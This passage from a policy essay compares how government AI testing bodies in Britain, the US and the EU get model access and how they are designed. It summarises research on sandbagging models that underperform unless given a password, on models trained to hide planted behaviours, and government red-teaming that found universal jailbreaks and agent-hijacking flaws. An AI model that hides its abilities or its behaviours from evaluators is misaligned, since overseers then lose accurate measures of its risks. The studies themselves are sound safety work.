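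*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes two deeper levels of access. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access lets a tester see all the model's internal calculations and train the model further, but it does not usually include the developer's training data.

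*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "outside-the-box" access to mean access to information about how a company built and deployed its model, including the training data, code and internal test results. This information helps testers choose better tests. For example, a tester who learns that the company tried its safeguards only in English knows to try other languages. But details of the safeguards also make their weak points easier to find, which is why companies worry about leaks.

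Depth of access matters a lot if a model hides what it can do, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by UK AISI and others, describes a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests unless they received a password. The other team had to find those two.

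In the first phase, the testers could query the models and inspect their internals but not train them. After 160 person-hours, they had judged one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly concluded that all three honest ones were sandbagging. In the second phase they could also train the models, and training on a single worked example of a test question was enough to bring out the hidden ability. They still judged only two models correctly, because the training sometimes improved the honest models too.

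That score is worse than guessing, but it understates the value of training. A government that wants to know whether a model can help build a weapon needs to measure that ability more than it needs to know whether the model was hiding it. Training let the researchers measure the hidden abilities of both sandbagging models. It may work less well on a model that learned to hide its abilities by itself, since the researchers used a fairly simple method to make these models hide theirs.

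Seeing a model's internals is not always useful. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 unwanted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools that read or altered the models' internals did worse than the best querying tools and sometimes reduced the agent's success. The agent ran on a small model, so a more capable one might use the same tools better.

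*How to train your model organism* (2026) found that querying a model tended to uncover a planted bias when the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (correlation 0.79). Querying will probably reveal less if future models write down less of their reasoning.

These experiments suggest that testers should first ask for permission to train a model and to send it unusual inputs. A developer can grant both voluntarily, but a law could also require them. A law is less able to replace goodwill when testers need an explanation. A company's engineers know which results are odd and which files matter, and a company that resents a legal demand can hand over thousands of documents without guidance. The second premise therefore seems right about advice and explanations but doubtful about access to the model itself.

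### What developers have granted and refused

Developers have given UK AISI and CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards off, which many regulators could not be sure of obtaining. They have been less generous with time and information. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers usually get days rather than weeks to do their work, and often cannot verify the technical information they receive. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. By comparison, three or four people in the sandbagging contest spent 240 person-hours on five models, at least a week and a half of full-time work each, and they were looking for only one kind of problem.

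Developers also refuse to give access to their models. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to UK AISI in September 2026. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. UK AISI had no power to punish Anthropic, so fear of punishment by the institute cannot explain the refusal.

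If legal powers made developers reluctant to share models, European bodies should wait longer for new ones, and one of them did. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, received Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic's selected partners. Brussels had been negotiating for access, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

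However, ENISA does not enforce the AI Act's rules on models, and part of the delay was due to an American export order. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that the order had cut ENISA off, while some early testers, including Cisco, kept a preview version. Supporters of legal powers could also cite the case, because news of ENISA's access came less than six weeks after the Commission's powers over models took effect, but the evidence is too muddled to support either side.

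### When silence is bad news

The argument from cooperation depends on companies keeping quiet unless they feel safe. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave a reason to expect the opposite. If buyers know that a seller can prove how good its product is, they will take silence as a sign that the product is bad. Sellers then reveal what they know because silence would hurt them more than disclosure would.

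Suppose four developers have run the same safety test and scored 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100. Each can publish its score or keep it secret, but cannot fake it. Outsiders assume that a silent developer has the average score of all the silent ones. If nobody publishes, outsiders assume every model scored 50, so the developers with 60 and 80 publish. The other two average 30, so the developer with 40 publishes too. Only the developer with 20 stays silent, and outsiders can infer that it scored lowest.

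Now add four developers that have not run the test. They have nothing to publish, and outsiders cannot distinguish them from a developer that is hiding a bad score. Suppose outsiders expect an untested model to score 50. The developers with 60 and 80 still publish, which leaves six silent developers with an average of

$$\frac{4 \times 50 + 20 + 40}{6} \approx 43$$

The developer with 40 now does better by staying silent, and the worst model passes for a 43.

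Outsiders seldom know whether an AI developer has had an incident, so they cannot fault it for staying silent. About three months passed before Australian officials learned that an OpenAI agent had entered a government website, and until then they had no reason to ask. Voluntary reporting is therefore likely to miss serious incidents even when officials and companies have a good relationship.

Pre-release testing could be more like the first case, because a developer either gives UK AISI a model or does not. But outsiders can penalise a refusal only if they hear about it, and at present nobody has to announce one. The example also suggests a fairly modest legal duty, which is to require all eight developers to run the test. None could then pass as untested, and most would publish their scores even if the law did not require it.

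The theory assumes that outsiders care about the scores and that developers lose nothing by publishing them. If publishing gave away trade secrets worth 15 points to a developer, the developers with 20 and 40 in the first example might both stay silent, because even the higher scorer would get only 25 for publishing, compared with 30 for silence. A fine for a bad score would have the same effect. The argument from cooperation is right that punishing companies for what they reveal gives them a reason to reveal less, but a regulator can give them a reason to reveal more by punishing concealment more heavily than bad results.

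### Compulsion with protection

Denmark has put this idea into law for aviation. In 1997 its civil aviation authority had to release the contents of pilots' reports under a freedom of information law. The next year it received half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the authority's directors. A 2001 law made it illegal not to report a safety problem and illegal for officials to disclose the report. The authority could not use a report to prosecute the person who filed it.

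Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) says that reports of problems in flight rose by more than 75% after the law changed. The authority was judging its own scheme, and much of the rise may have been a recovery from an earlier fall. If reports had fallen from 100 to 50, a 75% increase would bring them back only to about 88. The law also changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from making reporting compulsory. Still, the reports went to the regulator itself. The American pilots' union had thought that could not work, but the Danish law gave reporters protection that the regulator could not withdraw on its own.

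A similar law for AI could require developers to report incidents and near misses, and waive penalties for those they report promptly. Australia's rapid review has proposed exploring such protections. The FAA's conditions would need some changes, because a pilot may go five years without a second violation, but a company that runs thousands of AI agents could use up its protection in a week. Legislators might instead withhold protection from a company that repeats the same kind of failure. The FAA's exclusion of accidents seems worth keeping, so that a developer whose agent damaged a hospital's computers would have to report the incident but could still face a penalty.

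Compulsory access to models also creates a risk of leaks. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting testers use deeper tools through a controlled interface, so they never hold a copy of the model. Developers could show sensitive documents in a secure room, give testers accounts that expire, and log everything they do. Other industries already use such methods. These safeguards take staff time, and some of the newer technical tools are still too slow for very large models. But a developer that can rely on such safeguards has less reason to refuse access or to fight a demand for it in court.

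Confidentiality can also protect a company that has something to hide, because outsiders cannot penalise it for withholding information if they do not know it has done so. Legislators could reduce this problem by keeping the contents of reports and tests secret but publishing which developers had submitted a model, how long the testers had it, and whether the testers could train it.

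## Whether the tester and the regulator should be one body

A government that decides to legislate has to choose whether to give its testers the new powers or set up a separate regulator. The EU gives both testing and regulation to the AI Office, South Korea divides them between an institute and a ministry, and the UK has a tester but no regulator.

### The case for each design

The main advantage of a single body is that less information is lost between a finding and an order. Its testers can explain an odd result directly to its lawyers, who can tell them what evidence a court would need. It also doesn't have to convince a second agency that the danger is real.

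Before the Canadian institute opened, the law student Sarah Rosa made a case for combining the two roles in *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?*, an article for the Schwartz Reisman Institute. Rosa observed that the British institute's voluntary approach had led to "very limited buy-in" from companies, and argued that Canada could avoid this by letting its institute compel access when a company refused to cooperate. Rosa also suggested requiring the institute's approval before a system went on the market, so that it could block any system that failed safety standards or posed excessive risks in testing. This would go further than EU law. Rosa expected the powers to come in stages because Canada had not passed the necessary legislation, and it still has not.

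The complaint about buy-in looked out of date by May 2026, when UK AISI was dealing with every frontier company, but the refusals in September made it seem relevant again.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee would not give UK AISI regulatory powers. It argues mainly on democratic grounds that ministers, not scientists, should decide which risks society should accept. It also wants to protect the institute's talent and developers' voluntary cooperation, both of which would presumably suffer if developers saw its testers as prosecutors. A separate regulator would be particularly useful when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, because it could hear both sides without having run the tests itself.

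Another parliamentary committee proposed a similar design for different reasons. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many British regulators deal with some harms from AI but that no single body coordinates them. It also found that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the companies that use their systems. Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) reports that the committee wants a new oversight body "with teeth" that covers the whole AI supply chain. The committee's main concerns are discrimination, privacy and redress. UK AISI would be an odd choice for this role because ministers removed bias from its remit in 2025.

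The Federation of American Scientists wants outside assessors to catch the NSA's technical mistakes. It compares its proposal to FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud services. In FedRAMP, as in the proposal, government agencies keep the final decision.

Those who want only a technical centre, such as Reynolds, the British business secretary, doubt that developers would keep sharing models if the law compelled them to. The American version of the argument relies less on access to models. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, said that safety was the developers' responsibility and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

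A technical centre can also do good without access to unreleased models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AI safety nonprofits around the world have adopted UK AISI's evaluation tools. This is a good reason to fund testers, but the tools would be just as useful if a regulator existed.

The invented numbers in the formula $P = s \times t \times a$ give a rough idea of how well two bodies would have to work together. Suppose the regulator obtains the models ($s$ = 90%) and the technical centre tests them ($t$ = 80%). The regulator accepts a share $h$ of the centre's findings and acts effectively on 80% of those. The result is

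$$P = 0.9 \times 0.8 \times h \times 0.8 = 0.576\,h$$

The regulator alone scored 36%, so the pair does better if $h$ is above about 63%. A single body has no such loss, and would score 57.6% if it could hire testers as good as the centre's. The choice therefore depends largely on whether good testers will work for a regulator, and on whether a regulator will listen to testers it does not employ. The United States shows how serious the second problem can be, since it is unclear whether CAISI had any part in the June decision to restrict Anthropic's models.

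### An investigator that cannot give orders

The NTSB is the best-known example of a safety body that was separated from its regulator. Congress created it in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. A 1974 law made the board fully independent because its investigators might have to criticise the department.

Recipients accepted more than 80% of the board's recommendations over the following decades, but a refusal could have fatal consequences. In February 1988 a fire broke out in the cargo hold of an American Airlines jet. The board asked the FAA to require smoke detectors and fire extinguishers in holds of that type, and the FAA declined, mainly because of the cost. In May 1996 a fire in such a hold brought down ValuJet Flight 592 in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. The FAA issued the rule in 1998.

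The board listed the FAA's failure to require the equipment among the probable causes of the ValuJet crash. A department of the FAA would probably not have published that conclusion. A separate technical body can examine the regulator's mistakes as well as the industry's, and this is the best argument for separation from the NTSB's history. However, the board gave the right advice in 1988, and nobody was required to follow it for another ten years.

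Although the NTSB has no enforcement powers, it is also stronger than UK AISI in that it can subpoena evidence, so an airline cannot stop an investigation by refusing to cooperate. The NTSB investigates accidents that have already happened, whereas an AI safety body aims to prevent the first one.

### The split of the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging civilian nuclear power and making it safe. By the early 1970s, critics thought the commission was neglecting safety. Its reactor development division controlled much of the safety research that its regulators needed. Some of the commission's researchers doubted that the emergency cooling systems in existing designs would work.

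Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and a separate agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over research and development.

In this split, Congress separated promotion from regulation. The same law gave the new regulator its own research office, so that it would no longer depend on the promoters for its science. The split is therefore closer to a precedent for keeping testing and regulation together than for separating them. Its lesson for AI concerns bodies such as CAISI and South Korea's science ministry, which are expected to help the industry as well as check it.

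The split did not immediately change how regulators thought. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulator, which was preoccupied with licensing plants and paid too little attention to overall safety. Many of its staff had come from the old agency.

More recently, critics have accused the regulator of the opposite fault, excessive caution. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told it to rewrite its mission statement so that its work would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. A regulator gets the blame for accidents and little credit for the benefits of what it approves, so separating it from the promoters probably makes it somewhat too cautious.

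### A regulator with its own scientists

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both judges the scientific evidence for new drugs and has the power to refuse them. A 1938 law, which followed the deaths of about 100 people from a poisonous medicine, required companies to send the agency evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the FDA did not object in time, the company could start selling it.

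In September 1960 the agency gave an application for the sedative thalidomide to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had just joined. Kelsey judged the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, despite pressure from the company. By late 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but few in the United States. An official without scientific training might not have doubted the evidence, and the company could have ignored Kelsey's doubts if she had lacked legal power.

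Congress strengthened the law in 1962, requiring companies to wait for explicit approval and to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman found in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after the change. Other researchers have disputed how much of the fall the law caused, but few doubt that it delayed some useful medicines.

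A single agency also has to judge its own past decisions. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's drug safety office, then told senators that the office that approved a drug also decided whether to act against it later, and was reluctant to admit a mistake. An AI safety body that had approved a model would have the same problem after an incident. The NTSB avoids this problem because it does not approve aircraft.

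The FDA's approach does not transfer directly to AI. Companies, rather than the agency, usually test drugs on patients, and FDA scientists check the data. The system works because a well-designed trial can show that a drug is safe enough to sell, and because the company cannot sell the drug until it has shown this. No evaluation can yet do the same for a frontier model, so an AI regulator with similar power would have to either refuse nearly every model or approve models on weak evidence.

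### Formal and real authority

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explain in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) why the person with the right to decide may not be the one who decides in practice. They call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority".

In their model, a boss and a subordinate must choose one of several projects, some of which would be disastrous. The boss has probability $E$ of finding out which project is best, and the subordinate has probability $e$. Each can raise their own probability by working harder, but the extra work is a burden.

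1. If the boss is informed, the boss picks the project that he or she likes best, which is worth $B$ to the boss.
2. If only the subordinate is informed, the subordinate recommends a favourite. The boss accepts, because choosing blindly would be worse, and gains $\alpha B$. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how far their interests agree.
3. If neither is informed, they do nothing and gain nothing.

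Before the cost of effort, the boss can therefore expect

$$EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B$$

The subordinate has real authority in the second case, although the boss could overrule any recommendation.

Knowledge is useful to the subordinate only when the boss lacks it, which happens with probability $1-E$. If getting a favourite project is worth $b$ to the subordinate, a little more knowledge is worth $(1-E)b$ per unit of $e$. The subordinate therefore has less reason to work at learning when the boss learns more independently.

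Suppose the subordinate's cost of effort is $\tfrac{1}{2}be^2$, which gives $e = 1-E$, and suppose $\alpha = 0.8$. If the boss is informed 20% of the time, the subordinate is informed 80% of the time, and the boss's expected gain is $0.712B$. If the boss works much harder and triples $E$ to 60%, $e$ falls to 40%, and the boss's expected gain rises only to $0.728B$. The chance that at least one of them is informed falls from 84% to 76%.

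The boss could also give the subordinate the formal right to decide. The subordinate's reward for learning is then $(1-\beta E)b$, where $\beta$ is the share of $b$ that the subordinate gets from the boss's favourite project. This is larger than $(1-E)b$ whenever $\beta$ is below 1 and the boss has some chance of being informed, so the subordinate works harder. The drawback is that an informed subordinate no longer has to do what the boss wants.

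Aghion and Tirole did not write about AI safety, so what follows is inference. If a regulator has no testers, it will usually accept the technical centre's advice, and the centre will have much of the real authority. If the regulator builds a second testing team to check the first, the centre's staff may investigate less thoroughly. I expect this effect to be modest at UK AISI, whose researchers are also motivated by their interest in the problem and their reputations. Aghion and Tirole's model assumes that anyone who is informed is right. Tests of AI systems can be wrong, and a second team could catch such errors, a benefit the formula leaves out.

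The model fits developers at least as well as testers, because a developer usually knows more about its AI system than any government does. A regulator with legal power but no means of testing would have to rely on the developer's account, and the developer would keep the real authority that the law was meant to take away. The AI Office faces this danger too if its small safety unit cannot keep up with its legal duties.

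### Why officials become experts

Sean Gailmard and John Patty ask in *Slackers and Zealots* (2007) why a public official would become an expert, when expertise takes years to acquire and may be worth little outside the job. They divide officials into "zealots", who care about policy, and "slackers", who do not.

The core of the argument fits into a single decision. Let $\sigma^2$ measure how uncertain the effects of a policy are, $w$ how much an official cares about getting it right, and $c$ the cost of learning enough to remove the uncertainty. An official who is free to choose the policy will learn if

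$$w\sigma^2 > c$$

A slacker has a $w$ of zero and never learns. A zealot learns, but only when it has discretion, because if the legislature has already fixed the policy, knowing more changes nothing and the zealot has no reason to incur $c$.

The legislature has to accept that zealots' preferences differ from its own. If the official's preferred policy is a distance $d$ from the legislature's, the legislature loses $d^2$ by delegating and $\sigma^2$ by deciding in ignorance, so it should delegate when $d^2 < \sigma^2$. With $\sigma^2 = 9$, for example, it should delegate to an expert two units away, for a loss of 4, but not to one four units away, for a loss of 16. Job security also matters in the full model, because officials who expect to lose their jobs soon have little time to use what they learn.

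Applied to AI, again by inference, the theory predicts that testers will learn more and stay longer if decisions depend on their findings, which favours a single body. It also predicts that such a body would attract people with strong views about AI, whose idea of an acceptable risk may differ from Parliament's. The British committee's insistence that ministers decide which risks to accept is a sensible response to this problem.

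UK AISI doesn't fit the theory well, because it recruited excellent researchers without having any powers. They may have believed that ministers and developers would listen to them, which is a kind of real authority. In that case, the most committed staff would be the first to leave if the institute's advice stopped mattering. CAISI's recent history fits the prediction about job security better, since specialists have little reason to spend years learning the work when the government fires a director within days.

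Separate bodies could get some of the same benefit if the law required the regulator to respond publicly to each of the technical centre's findings, as the FAA must respond to the NTSB. The testers would know that the regulator could not silently ignore their work, and elected politicians would still control the orders.

### How each design can be captured

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public, whether or not bribery is involved. In February 2024 a House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of capture in AI as companies competed to dominate a huge market, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024).

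Companies gain less by capturing a technical centre than a regulator, since the centre cannot issue fines or orders. But the centre depends on them more, because a developer embarrassed by one of its reports may not give it access to the next model. UK AISI has resisted this pressure at least some of the time. In October 2026 it published an unflattering investigation of Claude Mythos 5, weeks after Anthropic had withheld a newer model. Outsiders cannot know whether it has chosen not to publish other criticisms.

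A regulator can demand access, so it has less to fear from angering a company, but it may come to depend on industry in other ways. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund a large part of the FDA's reviews, in return for review deadlines. Reviews became much faster, but *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter et al., 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. AI safety bodies should probably avoid this kind of funding, particularly because the industry consists of a few large companies.

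Staff move between government and the companies under both designs. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining UK AISI, and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI before joining the American institute. Elizabeth Kelly, that institute's first director, later went to Anthropic. Sunak became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025, and said he would give the money to charity. Nothing suggests that any of them favoured a company while in government. But officials who hope for a job at a developer may hesitate to annoy it, and this is hard to observe from outside.

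The same thing happens at the FDA. *Future jobs of FDA's haematology-oncology reviewers* (Bien and Prasad, 2016) found that 15 of 26 cancer-drug reviewers who left the agency went on to work or consult for drug companies.

A ban on such moves would deprive governments of most of the people who understand frontier models. A waiting period before former officials can join companies they have tested would be more practical, but it would make recruitment even harder for a government that already pays less than the companies. Separate bodies give some protection because a company would have to influence both, and either could expose the other's failures, as the NTSB did with the FAA after the ValuJet crash. But the protection is weak if the regulator's staff know so little that they turn to the developers for explanations.

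### Amodei's proposal

Companies can also capture a regulator before it exists, by writing the law that creates it. Critics have made this charge against Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has published several proposals in 2026 for regulating frontier AI.

In June, the same month as the export-control letter to Anthropic, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggested modelling the system on the FAA. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The tester could be a government agency or one of several private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could then block a model, but only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of these four areas, and the law would have to guard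 against political favouritism.

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

1. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
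2. Government agencies, licensed third parties or both would test every frontier model, and the government could block public releases as well as internal training and use.
3. Evaluators embedded in each company would have "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model may help to build the next one.
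5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

This is closest to the two-body design, because testers would supply the evidence and the government would decide under a "well-defined administrative process". But Amodei leaves open who the testers are, which matters a lot for capture. A private tester that developers choose and pay could lose customers by being strict. The government could reduce this problem by assigning testers to companies itself.

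The power to block internal training and use goes beyond anything in the EU's rules, and it would address the British committee's concern about models that cause harm before release. Amodei's main argument for compulsion is that the "defection of one company" would be enough to endanger the public. Anthropic's own conduct suggests that a company in a race can accept a short delay on its own more easily than a long one. It now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on future models. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for everyone.

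### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture". According to VandeHei and Allen, he argued that a large developer can absorb the fixed costs of risk assessments and audits, especially if it sells a single family of models, but that companies building many small, specialised models for businesses could not.

Simple arithmetic supports his argument: if compliance cost $10 million a year, a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.05% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half. A rule with that effect could protect Anthropic from competitors, whatever Amodei intended.

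The obvious answer is to exempt small companies, and Sacks has partly accepted it. In October he criticised a draft bill by Anthropic that was circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". He objected to the threshold of $10^{25}$ calculations, which he expected would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The objection is fair for any fixed threshold, because computing power gets cheaper and models that were once at the frontier become ordinary products. A regulator could raise the threshold over time, or the law could cover only companies that spend a very large amount on training.

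But with an exemption, the law may miss some dangerous models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Raising the threshold increases that risk, while lowering it strengthens Sacks's argument.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that many safety advocates had the opposite complaint about the October draft, that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to revise it. The company's head of federal affairs said the draft put its published framework into legal language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything it wanted. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, still considered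 the draft a very bad sign, even as an opening offer, because it implied that Anthropic would accept something weaker.

A large company can therefore benefit from a law that is too weak as well as from one that is too expensive for its rivals. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, points out that Anthropic publicly opposed California's SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and then endorsed the much weaker SB 53. Amodei says the risks were too poorly understood in those years for anything beyond transparency. This argument is respectable, and many people with no stake in Anthropic made it, but it was also convenient for the company.

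The November proposal would burden Anthropic too, because the government could stop it from training or using its own models. A company seeking only to burden its rivals would be unlikely to ask for that. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei first called for a slowdown. Limiting the whole industry's pace might help the leading company stay ahead. Outsiders cannot establish Amodei's motives, and those motives matter less than the text of the law.

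Sacks treats the danger of capture as a reason not to adopt the plan. Karpf concludes instead that a race between a few unregulated companies is the worst arrangement, and that the companies should not write the rules for it. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wants regulation but would not let Anthropic and OpenAI design it. Karpf and Noah are more convincing, because without a law the same companies decide how much risk to take. But legislators would need technical advisers who do not work for a developer, and a public testing body is one of the few places to find them.

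## What each design has done for safety

Government testers in Britain and the United States have found weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic then fixed. There seems to be no equally clear public example from the EU AI Office, which gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026. This difference is weak evidence in favour of voluntary testing, because developers have much more reason to publicise successful cooperation than what a regulator made them do.

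### Safeguards that developers repaired

In July 2025 CAISI worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two new flaws that CAISI found. These could have let an attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites, and CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI seems to have found them after the launch, so customers were probably already using the flawed version.

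From May to August 2025, UK AISI's testers attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. After each round, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the testers attacked again. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to changes in the product, and others to better enforcement of OpenAI's rules or further training of its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, anyone developing a way round all of them would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the account.

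Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers found a universal jailbreak that got past the company's classifiers. Anthropic redesigned the safeguard system instead of only blocking that technique. A redesign of this kind may also stop attacks that nobody has tried yet. The paper does not give a count of repairs.

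British official figures mostly measure how much work the institute does. *Our 2025 year in review*, by its then director Beaumont (2025), reported dozens of vulnerabilities from its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic. In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that developers had addressed a "large number" of vulnerabilities before release, but gave no figure (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The science department's annual report, DSIT (2026), reports that the institute has tested more than 30 models and allocates it £240 million over four years. The department's only key indicator for "technology you can trust" is the share of adults who recently came across harmful content online, which tests of frontier models hardly affect.

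The companies are the main source for what changed as a result of the centres' work. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI with "concrete security improvements" but refers readers to the two companies' posts for the details. UK AISI does the same. The companies chose which cases to describe, and they would probably have left out any serious finding they had ignored. Still, their accounts are specific, and the US and UK governments both endorsed them.

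Government testers seem to find flaws that even a rich company cannot easily find by itself or with private testers. Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI ran an unusually large search for flaws. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that automated testing used more than 700,000 hours of computing on AI chips, and that repairs cut the success rate of the best attack it found from 10% to zero. Four private organisations also tested the safeguards for over a month. UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks of the cyber safeguards in every round, often within hours. However, OpenAI gave UK AISI information that real attackers would lack, so criminals might have needed much longer to find the same weaknesses.

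### Warnings and release dates

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported. The institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones, and OpenAI released the model anyway.

Much the same had happened with GPT-5.5. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that UK AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final version worked. Neither account mentions a postponed launch. In terms of the formula $P = s \times t \times a$, UK AISI seems good at finding dangers, but developers may fix only the examples it reports.

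UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests. According to the trade association techUK, the report found that safeguards had improved but that protection varied substantially between developers and between kinds of misuse. OpenAI's stronger results for biology than for cyber-attacks fit this pattern. However, the time it takes to jailbreak a model is a poor measure of progress, because testers also get better and some developers now give them more information.

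The US government had a clearer effect on a release, apparently without relying on a test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says that the company showed officials its plans and the models' capabilities in advance. At their request, it limited the preview, which began on 26 June, to a small group of trusted partners. It released the models to everyone 13 days later. OpenAI does not attribute the request to a CAISI finding. The government had used export controls against Anthropic two weeks before the preview, so OpenAI had good reason to agree.

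### What the AI Act has changed

Researchers can look for the AI Act's influence by comparing the safety frameworks that developers published before and after it applied. In these documents, companies explain how they will test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the model-evaluation nonprofit METR, dates the first frameworks to September 2023, almost a year before the Act became law. Twenty companies have promised frameworks under a voluntary agreement from the Seoul summit, and twelve had published one by December 2025.

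The EU therefore did not invent the practice, though it may have improved it. METR's December 2025 edition covers several updated frameworks and refers to the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53. Both sets of rules appeared in the second half of 2025, so the date of a company's update cannot show which of them caused it, or whether the company would have made it anyway. Tracing a change to the EU would require more direct evidence, such as a framework that cites the Code as the reason for a new commitment.

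Signing the Code does not predict publication well either. Meta refused to sign but is among the twelve companies, while Mistral AI signed but is not among them. Signatories give their frameworks to the AI Office and do not always have to publish them, so the office may know of improvements that outsiders cannot see.

The Code has evidently not given outside testers much more time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a post by miclchen in a personal newsletter. METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in August 2025, which matches the guideline. But that access began in the month the Code appeared, so the Code probably had little to do with it. In September, UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Anthropic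 had signed the Code. Anthropic may have met the guideline through its own tests.

So far the Act's most visible effect has been on the information companies share. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, and the AI Office has asked them for more, including what they have changed since. If the Commission publishes the answers, outsiders may finally see specific changes that followed its questions, though the companies might have made them because of the incidents rather than the questions.

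### Delays in Europe and Britain

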